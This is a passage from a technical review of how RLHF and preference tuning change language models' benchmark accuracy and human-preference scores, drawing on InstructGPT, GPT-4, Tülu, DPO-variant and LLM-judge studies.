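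At 52 billion parameters, preference and benchmark scores therefore both rose, at least without examples in the prompt. But the preference gain is measured from the context-distilled model and the benchmark gain from the plain model, so context distillation may account for part of the improvement in accuracy.

The large RLHF models led the plain language models when the prompt contained only a question, but the lead vanished when both versions were given worked examples. This suggests that RLHF mainly elicited abilities the models already had, by training them to treat a question as something to answer. A plain model given only a question has to infer from the text that it should answer, and in what form. Worked examples supply that information, which would explain why they removed the lead. If RLHF had added new facts or improved reasoning, the large models should have kept their lead even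 with examples.

A coding experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them the usual RLHF, with almost no code in the preference data. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the small models got worse and the large ones got modestly better. The researchers also tested the 52-billion-parameter code model without RLHF, prompting it with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample conversations, including a couple of coding examples. It did slightly better than the RLHF model, which shows that the ability was already there before RLHF.

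The smallest InstructGPT model shows a similar reversal on SST, which tests whether a model can classify film-review snippets as positive or negative. PPO raised zero-shot accuracy from 59.2% to 81.7%. With examples in the prompt, however, the PPO model scored lower than GPT-3, at 79.4% compared with 84.2%.

These results don't prove that RLHF added nothing. A prompt full of solved test questions differs from the conversations used in RLHF, so it may lower the trained model's scores and hide a real gain. Bai and colleagues warn that RLHF narrows the range of text a model readily produces, which makes rigidly formatted tests harder to interpret. An average over seven tests can also stay level while individual scores move in opposite directions. Finally, the solved questions in the prompt might teach the plain model something that RLHF had already trained into the other model.

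The link between model size and the alignment tax is also less secure than it looks. Bai and colleagues collected their preference data from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it suited those models best, and their larger models were trained with RLHF for longer. InstructGPT shows the opposite trend on some tests. PPO without pretraining text lowered zero-shot F1 on SQuAD by 6.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 11.2 at 6 billion and 20.6 at 175 billion. The two teams used different tests, rewards and starting models, but both included HellaSwag. On that test, Bai and colleagues found gains in their large models without pretraining text, while OpenAI's PPO model lost accuracy at every size. Large models can evidently avoid the tax, but size alone does not guarantee that they will.

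### GPT-4 on 28 exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining and that RLHF does not significantly affect it.

Scores on individual exams changed more than the average did. They fell on 15 exams and rose on 13, and the typical change was 5.5 points. AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7% and AP Calculus from 66.7% to 57.8%, while AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7% and the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, from 57.5% to 67.5%. Much of this could be chance. For example, the rise from 20% to 32% on the AMC 12, a 25-question school mathematics competition, is a difference of three correct answers.

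This variation also makes the average imprecise. The 28 changes have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so the standard error of their mean is about 1.3 points. If the exams are treated as a random sample, the data are consistent with a true average effect anywhere from a loss of about two points to a gain of about three. This range rules out an average loss as large as InstructGPT's worst results, but not a loss of one or two points.

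The prompt for both versions of GPT-4 included several solved questions with written explanations, and each version wrote its own explanation before giving a letter. The prompt thus gave the base model the answer format and the habit of reasoning in writing, the two things that RLHF might otherwise have elicited. The elicitation account predicts equal scores under these conditions, but such scores reveal little about how the two versions would compare if a user typed in only the question.

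OpenAI reported one large improvement after RLHF, on TruthfulQA, where the GPT-4 base model had been only slightly better than GPT-3.5. It had not checked whether the post-training data contained questions from that test. OpenAI also found that post-training made GPT-4's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy.

The GPT-4 Technical Report gives exam results but not how often people preferred the released GPT-4 to its base model. Labelers preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts, but those models are from different generations and both had already been trained as assistants. It is safe to assume that people would have preferred the released GPT-4 to its base model, but the size of that gain is unknown.

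### GPT-4 on medical questions

A team from Microsoft and OpenAI had access to the same base model and got less reassuring results. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) compares both versions on 14 sets of medical questions, including practice material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and reports that the base model scored 3 to 5 points higher. These are some of the results, in percent correct.

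| Test | Base, no examples | Released, no examples | Base, five examples | Released, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE self-assessment, Step 2 | 90.6 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| USMLE sample exam, Step 1 | 84.9 | 80.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| MedQA, US questions with four options | 84.5 | 78.9 | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| PubMedQA, questions about research abstracts | 80.4 | 75.2 | 77.4 | 74.4 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 93.8 | 93.0 | 92.7 | 93.8 |

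In a simple average of all 18 scores that the paper gives for each version, the base model led by 3.7 points without examples and 2.5 points with five. It led on every score without examples and on all but two with them. Such a consistent pattern is hard to attribute to chance, unlike the score changes on OpenAI's exams.

In this study the models had to answer with a single letter and could not write an explanation first. Nori and colleagues also used a software setting that pushed the models to choose only among the valid letters, so the released model can't have lost many points by rambling or answering in the wrong form. The base model needed little help to understand the task, because the prompt introduced a set of multiple-choice questions with answers and stopped where the letter should come. RLHF can elicit little more from a model under such a prompt, so any harm it does is easier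 to see. The released model also received a slightly different prompt, rewritten as a conversation, which could account for some of the gap. Five examples narrowed the gap by about a third, which suggests that part of the problem lay in how the released model responded to the prompt without examples.

Two results suggest that the ban on explanations did not cause the loss in the medical study, though an assistant trained to explain itself might do worse when forced to answer at once. When the researchers let the released GPT-4 reason step by step on the USMLE sample exam, its score did not improve. GPT-4 also dropped from 77.9% to 74.7% on the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, the one medical exam in OpenAI's list, even though it could write explanations. That loss is about as large as the one in the medical study. So the two reports may not conflict, since a small loss in medicine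 could be real and still disappear in an average over art history, chemistry and wine. One exam is weak evidence for this, and repeated runs of both versions under both kinds of prompt would settle it.

### Recent releases and the problem of attribution

Developers of fully open models now publish more intermediate versions from training. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes the way a model uses its knowledge, examined six base models from four developers. The researchers could follow the change stage by stage in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 because the developers had released a version after each stage. For the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, they compared the base and final versions.

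*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a model family released with its data and training recipes, gives separate scores for successive steps of post-training. Its main release tables compare the finished models with other developers' assistants, all with extended reasoning switched off. These tables omit Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model judges the answers, because the judge was unavailable for those runs. They therefore lack the score closest to a win rate and can't show whether approval and accuracy moved together.

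Base versions of closed models are harder to access. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, includes base and tuned versions of DeepSeek V3 and a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, but only post-trained versions of its three proprietary models (Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol). Unless a company publishes scores for its base model or grants access to it, as OpenAI did for the medical study, outsiders cannot compare the model before and after post-training.

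Comparing a model before and after RLHF still does not isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI calls the released GPT-4 an "RLHF model", but its training also included extra supervised data and rewards from GPT-4 classifiers that checked whether the model refused the right requests in the right style. A small net change can also result from larger changes that partly offset each other. On zero-shot HellaSwag, InstructGPT scored 2.6 points above GPT-3, although the SFT model scored 2.8 points below GPT-3. Someone who compared only GPT-3 and InstructGPT might have credited the preference data with a gain that depended on the added pretraining text.

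Reporting scores for every stage only partly solves this problem, because each stage's result also depends on the stages before it. Apertus 1.5 8B went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and then a final alignment stage, while OLMo 2 went through DPO before reinforcement learning. A gain at the DPO stage could therefore mean different things in the two models. In Apertus, the earlier reinforcement learning may already have made the easy improvements, or caused damage that DPO then repaired.

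*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) deals with this by training each model along five routes: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), and SFT then both in either order. Every route starts with SFT because the models had to learn to put an option number where the evaluation required it before any later stage could be measured. The study concerns the values that models express rather than their accuracy, but the same reason for starting with SFT applies to benchmarks.

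## Training experiments that vary one ingredient

Researchers can retrain the same open model many times and change one thing each time. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used during reinforcement learning. Most of their runs started from Tülu 2 13B, which the Allen Institute for AI had made by applying SFT to Meta's Llama 2.

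The study tested each version on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Factuality is the score on MMLU, and truthfulness is the score on TruthfulQA. Reasoning combines GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, with BIG-Bench Hard, a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks. Instruction following averages IFEval, in which a program checks constraints such as a minimum word count, and two versions of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares answers. Two-thirds of the instruction-following score is therefore a win rate, so the study tracks approval and accuracy in the same models.

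### Fourteen sets of preferences

The team first ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, including two versions of UltraFeedback. The table shows four of those runs, followed by two PPO runs on UltraFeedback.

| Training | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
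| DPO, Chatbot Arena 2024 (visitors' votes) | 55.7 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| DPO, PRM800k (right against wrong solutions) | 55.3 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| DPO, HH-RLHF (crowdworkers' choices) | 54.7 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback (GPT-4's scores) | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| PPO, UltraFeedback, 13B reward model | 56.0 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 71.5 | 91.8 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
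| PPO, UltraFeedback, 70B reward model | 55.4 | 53.9 | 47.3 | 72.3 | 91.9 | 55.8 | 62.8 |

Factuality stayed between 54.7 and 55.7 in all 14 DPO runs, within a point of the SFT model. Instruction following rose in 13 runs and truthfulness in 12, while coding rose in seven and fell in seven. Preference tuning thus affected approval and TruthfulQA fairly consistently, but its effect on coding depended on whose preferences the model learned.

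The votes from Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called, show how far approval and other scores can diverge. Training on the 2024 votes raised instruction following by 6.5 points but lowered safety by 33.7 and coding by 7.4. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The average fell only because of safety, and without that category it would have risen from 49.8 to 50.2. The coding loss doesn't seem typical of public votes, since training on the site's 2023 votes left coding slightly above the SFT score.

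PRM800k had nearly the opposite effect. The team built its pairs from mathematics problems that a model had solved once and failed once, and the preferred answer in each pair was the correct solution. Training on fewer than 7,000 pairs raised reasoning by 1.9 points and coding by 1.5, but lowered instruction following and truthfulness. This fits the covariance rule, because a reward for correct mathematics need not favour the responses that GPT-4 rates highly in general conversation.

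Leaked test questions probably don't explain the gain in truthfulness. The main runs used a version of UltraFeedback without prompts from TruthfulQA, and a separate run on 811 pairs that did use those prompts scored 55.7, slightly below the SFT model. However, two trained classifiers score each TruthfulQA reply for whether it is true and informative, and part of the gain could come from a more careful manner. The number of training pairs also mattered. With 500,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, DPO raised truthfulness to 67.4, but with a sample of 60,908 pairs from the same source it left the score at 56.2.

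In UltraFeedback, the most successful dataset, GPT-4 rated answers from 17 models on several qualities. Averaging those ratings worked slightly better than using GPT-4's single overall score. The strength of the models that wrote the answers mattered less. Training on 10,000 prompts with answers from only the strongest, middle or weakest group of models gave overall averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively.

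AlpacaFarm has one set of labels from people and another from GPT-4, which allows a closer comparison of human and AI labels. Training on the GPT-4 set led to higher scores on reasoning (49.1 against 47.6) and instruction following (46.3 against 44.5). But that set also contained twice as many pairs, and GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval part of the test, so the comparison doesn't establish that AI labels are better.

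### Algorithm, reward model and prompts

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on five datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both. PPO's overall average was 0.7 points higher. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Because PPO trains on answers the model generates during training, the two methods differ in their training text as well as their algorithm.

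The PPO models were far more likely than the DPO models to reason step by step on mathematics and reasoning problems, even without examples of such reasoning in the prompt. Ivison and colleagues think this may explain the gain in reasoning, which would make it a case of elicitation. The test prompts weaken that explanation somewhat, because they contained eight worked solutions for GSM8K and three for BIG-Bench Hard, which should have made the DPO models more likely to write out their reasoning too.

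Better reward models did not reliably produce better language models. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on more data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank answers, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the language model trained with it averaged 61.6, down from 62.2 with the original reward model. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone raised the average to 62.8, mostly because the score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, rose from 53% to 58%. A reward model of the same size trained on the larger mixture produced the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rate (31.6%) but only 51.5% on GSM8K.

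Changing the prompts used during PPO could also greatly help or harm results. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, GSM8K accuracy rose from the SFT model's 46% to 62%. This training used only the reward model's scores, without an answer key, so preference rewards can improve mathematics considerably when the prompts resemble the test and the reward model is good enough. Unfamiliar prompts worked poorly with weaker reward models.

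To train a general assistant, the team replaced some of UltraFeedback's prompts with math and coding prompts and found no overall benefit. In a second set of experiments, which started from Llama 3 8B, the same change lowered the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6, even though the reward model was the same.

### Training harder

A developer can also keep the same ingredients and train the model further from its starting point. When Ivison and colleagues extended their best PPO run from one epoch to three, AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, but IFEval peaked halfway through the first epoch and GSM8K peaked at the end of it. MMLU hardly changed. Lowering the KL penalty had a similar effect. AlpacaEval 2 was highest at the lowest setting, while GSM8K fell. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judged AlpacaEval 2, so stronger optimisation could keep raising that score after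 it had begun to lower others.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to vary tuning strength without a new training run for each setting. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B by SFT, then applied DPO on UltraFeedback to one added layer while freezing the rest. At each step of writing an answer, the model computes two sets of logits (the raw scores that it turns into token probabilities), one with the added layer and one without. The next token then comes from

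$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[s\,h_{\text{DPO}} + (1-s)\,h_{\text{SFT}}\big],$$

where $h$ stands for the logits and $s$ for the strength. Setting $s = 0$ gives the SFT model, $s = 1$ the tuned model, and larger values extrapolate beyond it. This approximates retraining with the KL weight $\beta$ divided by $s$.

In the results below, the Arena-Hard score is a win rate judged by a larger Qwen model, and the other scores come from tests with no worked examples in the prompt.

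| Strength | Llama: Arena-Hard | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: TruthfulQA | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: Arena-Hard | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: TruthfulQA | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 57.0 | 54.3 | 59.8 | 8.3 | 82.2 | 56.4 | 71.4 |
| 0.5 | 14.0 | 60.1 | 54.8 | 59.8 | 30.5 | 77.8 | 57.3 | 70.8 |
| 1 | 24.4 | 60.7 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.1 | 72.7 | 58.4 | 70.4 |
| 1.5 | 29.8 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 69.0 | 59.6 | 70.0 |
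| 2 | 34.3 | 54.7 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 50.3 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 69.3 |

On Qwen, the GSM8K score fell steadily by almost 17 points while the TruthfulQA score rose by nearly five. On Llama, the GSM8K score rose before it fell, so a developer who stopped at $s = 1$ would have seen approval, mathematics and truthfulness all improve. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so each score has a sampling error of a little over a point. That makes the early rise on Llama uncertain but can't explain the decline on Qwen.

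Apart from the token-by-token approximation, the covariance rule applies directly to this experiment. The strength $s$ corresponds to $\lambda$, and the reward of an answer is the logarithm of the factor by which DPO changed its probability. The rule therefore holds even for benchmark questions that never appeared in the preference data. On Qwen, the GSM8K answers that DPO had made relatively more likely were more often wrong, or at least more often failed the scoring rule. On TruthfulQA, the answers that DPO had made relatively more likely tended to score better for both models.

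The same training weakened Qwen's ability to continue a conversation. Zhu and colleagues used MT-Bench, in which a language model grades two successive replies out of ten. As the strength increased from 0 to 2, the grade for the first reply rose from 7.43 to 8.51, but the grade for the second fell from 7.01 to 5.58. In one example, the model solved a puzzle about five parked cars. When then asked to list the car colours from last to first, it ignored the puzzle and listed popular car colours.

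Zhu and colleagues suspected that the second-reply grade dropped because UltraFeedback contains only single-turn exchanges. They added a second epoch of SFT on longer conversations before the preference stage, which they left unchanged. This removed most of the drop, and the second-reply grade at strength 2 was 7.06.

In an earlier experiment, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to reduce such losses in OpenLLaMA-3B (*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*). After SFT, they repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the model on the one with the highest reward. The preference data came from Anthropic's crowdworkers. Translation and reading comprehension scores fell continuously as the reward rose, while scores on common-sense questions rose first and then fell, much as GSM8K scores later did on Llama.

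The most effective remedy was to average the model's weights before and after RLHF. The averaged model has weights $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta$, where $\theta_0$ is the weights after SFT, $\theta$ is the weights after RLHF, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Every remedy lowered the reward, but averaging kept more benchmark performance at a given reward than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early and penalising changes to the weights. Some of the benchmark loss was therefore avoidable at the same reward.

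Lin and colleagues also tried mixing in pretraining text, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. Even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, mixing did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. They suggest that the sample, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was too small to protect so many abilities. Averaging only the lower layers improved both reward and benchmark scores, so they developed a version with a different $\alpha$ for each part of the network and extended it to the larger Mistral-7B.

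### Preference margins are a poor guide to reasoning

Developers often monitor DPO through the preference margin, which measures how far training has separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tested whether a larger margin goes with better reasoning. He ran DPO on three 7-billion-parameter base models at 13 values of $\beta$, for 200 steps each. After each run he measured whether, on a few fixed questions, the model gave a correct continuation a higher probability per token than a wrong one.

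On Llama 2 7B, the preference margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 runs, so runs with larger margins tended to score lower on logic. On Mistral-7B the correlation was +0.27. Pollanen also describes the Llama model's logic score as frozen across the sweep, so the change in logic was small despite the strong correlation.

The evidence that benchmarks improved while reasoning got worse is weak. The logic test contained only three questions. Mistral's overall logic score turned positive in a narrow range of $\beta$ around 0.01, yet at 0.01 the model favoured the wrong continuation on two of the three. Different random seeds could also reverse the sign of the overall score. Pollanen reports that Mistral's GSM8K accuracy was highest at $\beta = 0.02$, where he calls the logic score strongly negative, but his table gives that score as −0.02.

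Pollanen also argues that damage from a high $\beta$ persists after $\beta$ is lowered. Across five seeds, Mistral models trained at $\beta = 0.02$ and then at 0.01 had an average logic score of −0.12, compared with +0.29 for models trained only at 0.01. But the first group trained for 400 steps and the second for 200, so the extra training alone could have caused the difference. A run of 400 steps at 0.01 would test this.

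Pollanen also describes $\beta$ in the opposite way from Ivison and colleagues. He treats a larger $\beta$ as stronger preference pressure, but in the KL-penalised objective a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. If his reported margins include the factor $\beta$, as the DPO loss does, the underlying gap in log probability on Mistral was about 2,800 at the smallest $\beta$ and 83 at the largest. The model may therefore have moved furthest at the smallest $\beta$, where he describes the pressure as lightest.

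Larger experiments support the more modest conclusion that the margin contains little information about accuracy. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), changing one setting of the loss during training on 60,000 pairs moved the final margin from 341 to 1,605, while accuracy on other tasks stayed between 49% and 52%. The choice of loss also determines much of the margin's size. Across several model families, the margin kept growing under DPO, to between 204 and 629, but settled near 5 under IPO, a variant with a squared loss.

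### Twenty versions of DPO

If the margin is a poor indicator of accuracy, changing the loss function might also make little difference. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared plain DPO with 19 variants on Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K training problems, not from human preferences, and the model had already been through post-training.

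None of the variants beat DPO by a statistically significant margin after correction for multiple comparisons. One, SimPO, did significantly worse, scoring 38.2% on GSM8K against DPO's 49.8%. The best, ORPO, scored 53.9%, and its lead over DPO would have been significant in a single comparison. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 2.3 points for DPO, the experiment could easily miss a real advantage of two or three points. A seeding bug also gave 12 of the 20 methods identical final training losses in all five runs, so the repeats were less independent than they appear.

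The choice of training method mattered mainly on the task that supplied the training problems. Models trained with five methods, including SFT and a form of GRPO, differed by 19.3 points on that task, GSM8K, but by only 0.5 points each on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the average of three general tests. Their average on the general tests was also almost the same as the starting model's.

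SimPO was the worst of the main preference methods on models of up to 3 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for SFT. Most of SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT came from the way Li scored the answers, which was a strict rule that required a particular format. Under a more flexible rule that accepted other forms, SimPO scored 4.9 points lower (a flexible rule can lose points by picking up a stray number) and SFT scored 3.9 points higher, which shrinks the lead to about 0.6 points.

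The 3-billion-parameter model shows the same problem on a larger scale. Before Li's training, it scored 62.9% under the flexible rule and 10.7% under the strict one. SFT raised the strict score to 18.4% and SimPO lowered it to 6.9%, but the model already solved most of the problems, so these small changes may have little to do with mathematical ability.

### Choosing which pairs to train on

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of benchmark losses in individual preference pairs. They score each pair for risk on three features:

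- how strongly the starting model already favours one answer, measured by average log probability per token
- how much the two answers differ in length
- how much vocabulary the pair shares with a collection of general-ability data.

The argument about length follows from the DPO margin. Let $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ be the average changes in log probability per token for the chosen and rejected answers, $\bar r$ the mean of those two numbers, $\Delta\ell$ the difference in length and $\bar\ell$ the average length. The margin before multiplication by $\beta$ is then

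$$m = \bar r\,\Delta\ell + (\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\bar\ell.$$

Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If training raises the log probability of every token in both answers by 0.01, the margin between the answers grows by 2, although the model has learned nothing about which is better. Kim and colleagues expect training on such pairs to change the model's weights a lot for little benefit.

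They also expect problems when the starting model strongly favours either answer in a pair. If it already favours the chosen answer, it has little to learn from the pair. If it favours the rejected one, training must overturn something the model learned earlier, which may disrupt other abilities.

To test this, they sorted pairs into groups by risk on one feature at a time and trained on each group. When they sorted by the starting model's preference, the average benchmark loss rose steadily from 0.08 points in the lowest-risk group to 0.84 in the fourth. When they sorted by length, the loss was 0.38 points in the lowest-risk group, 1.77 in the third and 1.35 in the fourth. When they sorted by shared vocabulary, benchmark losses showed no steady trend, but the preference gain fell from 3.80 points in the lowest-risk group to 2.61 in the fourth.

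These preference gains measure how often the model gives a higher probability to the chosen answer in held-out pairs from human preference datasets. They are not win rates, so they don't establish that people would like the answers the model writes. Still, the experiment shows that pairs from the same source can differ in how much they harm other abilities. Kim and colleagues combine the three features into one score, drop the riskiest pairs, and report that this protects benchmark performance without reducing the preference gain.

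*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) instead selects pairs with a clear preference, removing those in which the rejected answer's reward score is at least as high as the chosen one's. The two approaches are compatible, because a pair can have a large difference in quality that the starting model's probabilities don't yet reflect. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the gap in capability between the two models that wrote the answers from the difference between the individual answers.

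### Preference data within a longer pipeline

According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the DPO stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model used 125,000 pairs whose preferred answer was chosen by model size, another 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the model-size pairs alone, so the rise in sycophancy at the DPO stage depended partly on how the developers chose the preferred answers.

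Tülu 3, Olmo 3's predecessor, went through the same three stages in the same order. Ettinger and colleagues reported that Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct's AlpacaEval score fell by about ten points during RLVR but ended above its SFT level. DPO must therefore have raised the score by more than RLVR lowered it. Most of the gain in preference scores in that pipeline thus came from DPO, and a large part of the gain in mathematics came from RLVR.

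Even here, the SFT stage isn't a neutral baseline. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model started from a reasoning model, but its SFT examples had their reasoning removed. Later stages could therefore restore a reasoning habit that the model had partly lost. The Olmo 3 developers also released "RL-Zero" models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Researchers can use these to study rewards without the effects of SFT and DPO, but they have no preference stage to compare.

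### Why one dataset can raise or lower mathematics

Ivison et al. and Zhu et al. both used UltraFeedback, but reasoning improved in some of their models and declined in others. DPO raised the reasoning average of Tülu 2 13B by 3.1 points but, with the same data and settings, lowered that of the Llama 3 8B model by 2.4. PPO with the large reward model raised the Llama model's average by 2.2 points, so changing the training method was enough to turn a decline into a gain on the same starting model.

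The models' mathematics performance before preference tuning may explain part of the pattern. Tülu 2 started at 46% on GSM8K and improved with DPO. In Zhu and colleagues' study, the Llama model started at 57% and improved before declining, while the Qwen model started at 82% and declined from the beginning. UltraFeedback's answers came from models available by 2023, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker Pythia-12B. Many of its preferred answers may contain worse mathematics than Qwen2.5 already writes, so DPO could push that model towards weaker solutions. PPO partly avoids this problem because it scores the model's own answers. No experiment here tests this explanation directly, and the Qwen and Llama models also differ in pretraining.

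The evaluations also differed: Ivison and colleagues put eight worked solutions in the GSM8K prompt and accepted the last number in the reply, while Zhu and colleagues gave no examples. A change in answer format could therefore have caused correct solutions to be marked wrong in Zhu's study but not in Ivison's. Li's results show that this can change the score of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters by several points, and that of a smaller one by more than 50. Part of the apparent effect of model size may have the same cause.

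AI labels alone don't explain the conflict, because the gains on Tülu 2 and the losses on Qwen both came from training on data scored by GPT-4. Human labels also had mixed effects. Arena votes raised Tülu 2's reasoning score by more than two points, while Anthropic's crowdworker choices lowered it by nearly two. The crowdworker data and the large Stack Exchange set each raised truthfulness by about ten points, so the truthfulness gain doesn't require an AI to choose the better answer.

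## Whether preferred models also score higher on benchmarks

When models differ greatly in size, the ones people prefer usually also answer more test questions correctly. Among models of similar ability the link looks weaker, partly because voters and LLM judges also favour long, formatted and cheerful answers. Retraining one model shows what a dataset or an algorithm does to it, but most published scores come from different models built by different companies, so comparing them doesn't show what RLHF did to any one model.

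### Four sizes of one model

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) studied Meta's four Llama 2 Chat models (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters). Paid annotators compared each model's replies with those of GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn samples, and at least three people rated every pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged these ratings into 55 scores per model, covering areas such as factual questions, coding and safety, and correlated each average with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks.

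Most of the correlations between human ratings and benchmark scores were strongly positive. HellaSwag, TriviaQA and several MMLU subjects were among the benchmarks that best matched the ratings. But ratings for safety and for prompts that tried to provoke dishonest or harmful replies fell as most benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to provoke into such replies, or that the safety tests may be poor. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering had no clear relation to most benchmarks.

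These correlations can't show the effect of RLHF because all four models had been through it. The models differed in size, and larger models do better at nearly everything. If RLHF had lowered every model's benchmark accuracy by five points and raised every model's human rating by a fixed amount, the correlation across the four sizes would be the same as without RLHF, since adding a constant to a set of scores doesn't change its correlation with another set. To study RLHF this way, researchers would have to correlate the changes in benchmark accuracy and human rating that it produced at each size.

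Four models are also a very small sample. If two sets of four scores were independent draws from normal distributions, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely, so one pair in ten would exceed 0.8 by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues report that three dimensions account for the whole table of correlations, and they interpret the largest as general ability. But four models can't produce more than three dimensions, because subtracting the mean of four scores leaves only three numbers free to vary.

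Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's human ratings from its benchmark scores, using a linear regression fitted to the other three models. The predictions were mostly close, but the regression had about 150 predictors and was fitted to only three models. If benchmark scores and ratings both rise with model size, a line fitted to three sizes will often pass near the fourth. They warn against reading too much into this result.

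### Eight leading models

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found weaker agreement when they compared eight top-performing models on four public evaluations. Two of these, LiveBench and HELM, are collections of questions with answer keys. The other two are Chatbot Arena, which collects human votes, and Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge on 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena.

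| Pair of evaluations | What they compare | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | Accuracy with accuracy | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | LLM judge with human votes | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | Accuracy with human votes | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | Accuracy with human votes | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | Accuracy with LLM judge | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | Accuracy with LLM judge | 0.40 |

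Evaluations of the same kind agreed best. Human votes followed accuracy more closely than the LLM judge's ratings did, so a judge can agree with voters fairly well and still be a worse guide to correctness. With only eight models, though, these correlations are uncertain. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.4 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.40, and 0.7 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.94.

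These figures are compatible with the strong correlations among the Llama 2 models, because the correlation could differ between two groups of models even if the tests and voters were the same. Suppose a model's benchmark score and its win rate each equal its general ability plus a separate, unrelated component with a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of $V$ across the models, the two scores have a correlation of $V/(V+1)$. The correlation is 0.9 when $V = 9$, which might describe models ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and 0.5 when $V = 1$, which might describe eight leading models. A developer choosing between two similar versions of a model is closer to the second case, where win rate is a weaker predictor of benchmark score.

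### What an LLM judge rewards

To find out what else influenced the judge, Feuer and colleagues rewrote its instructions so that it compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The models they tested included GPT versions, several fine-tuned forms of Llama 3 8B and the tiny OPT-125M. Across four judges, the models' overall scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with their style scores, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

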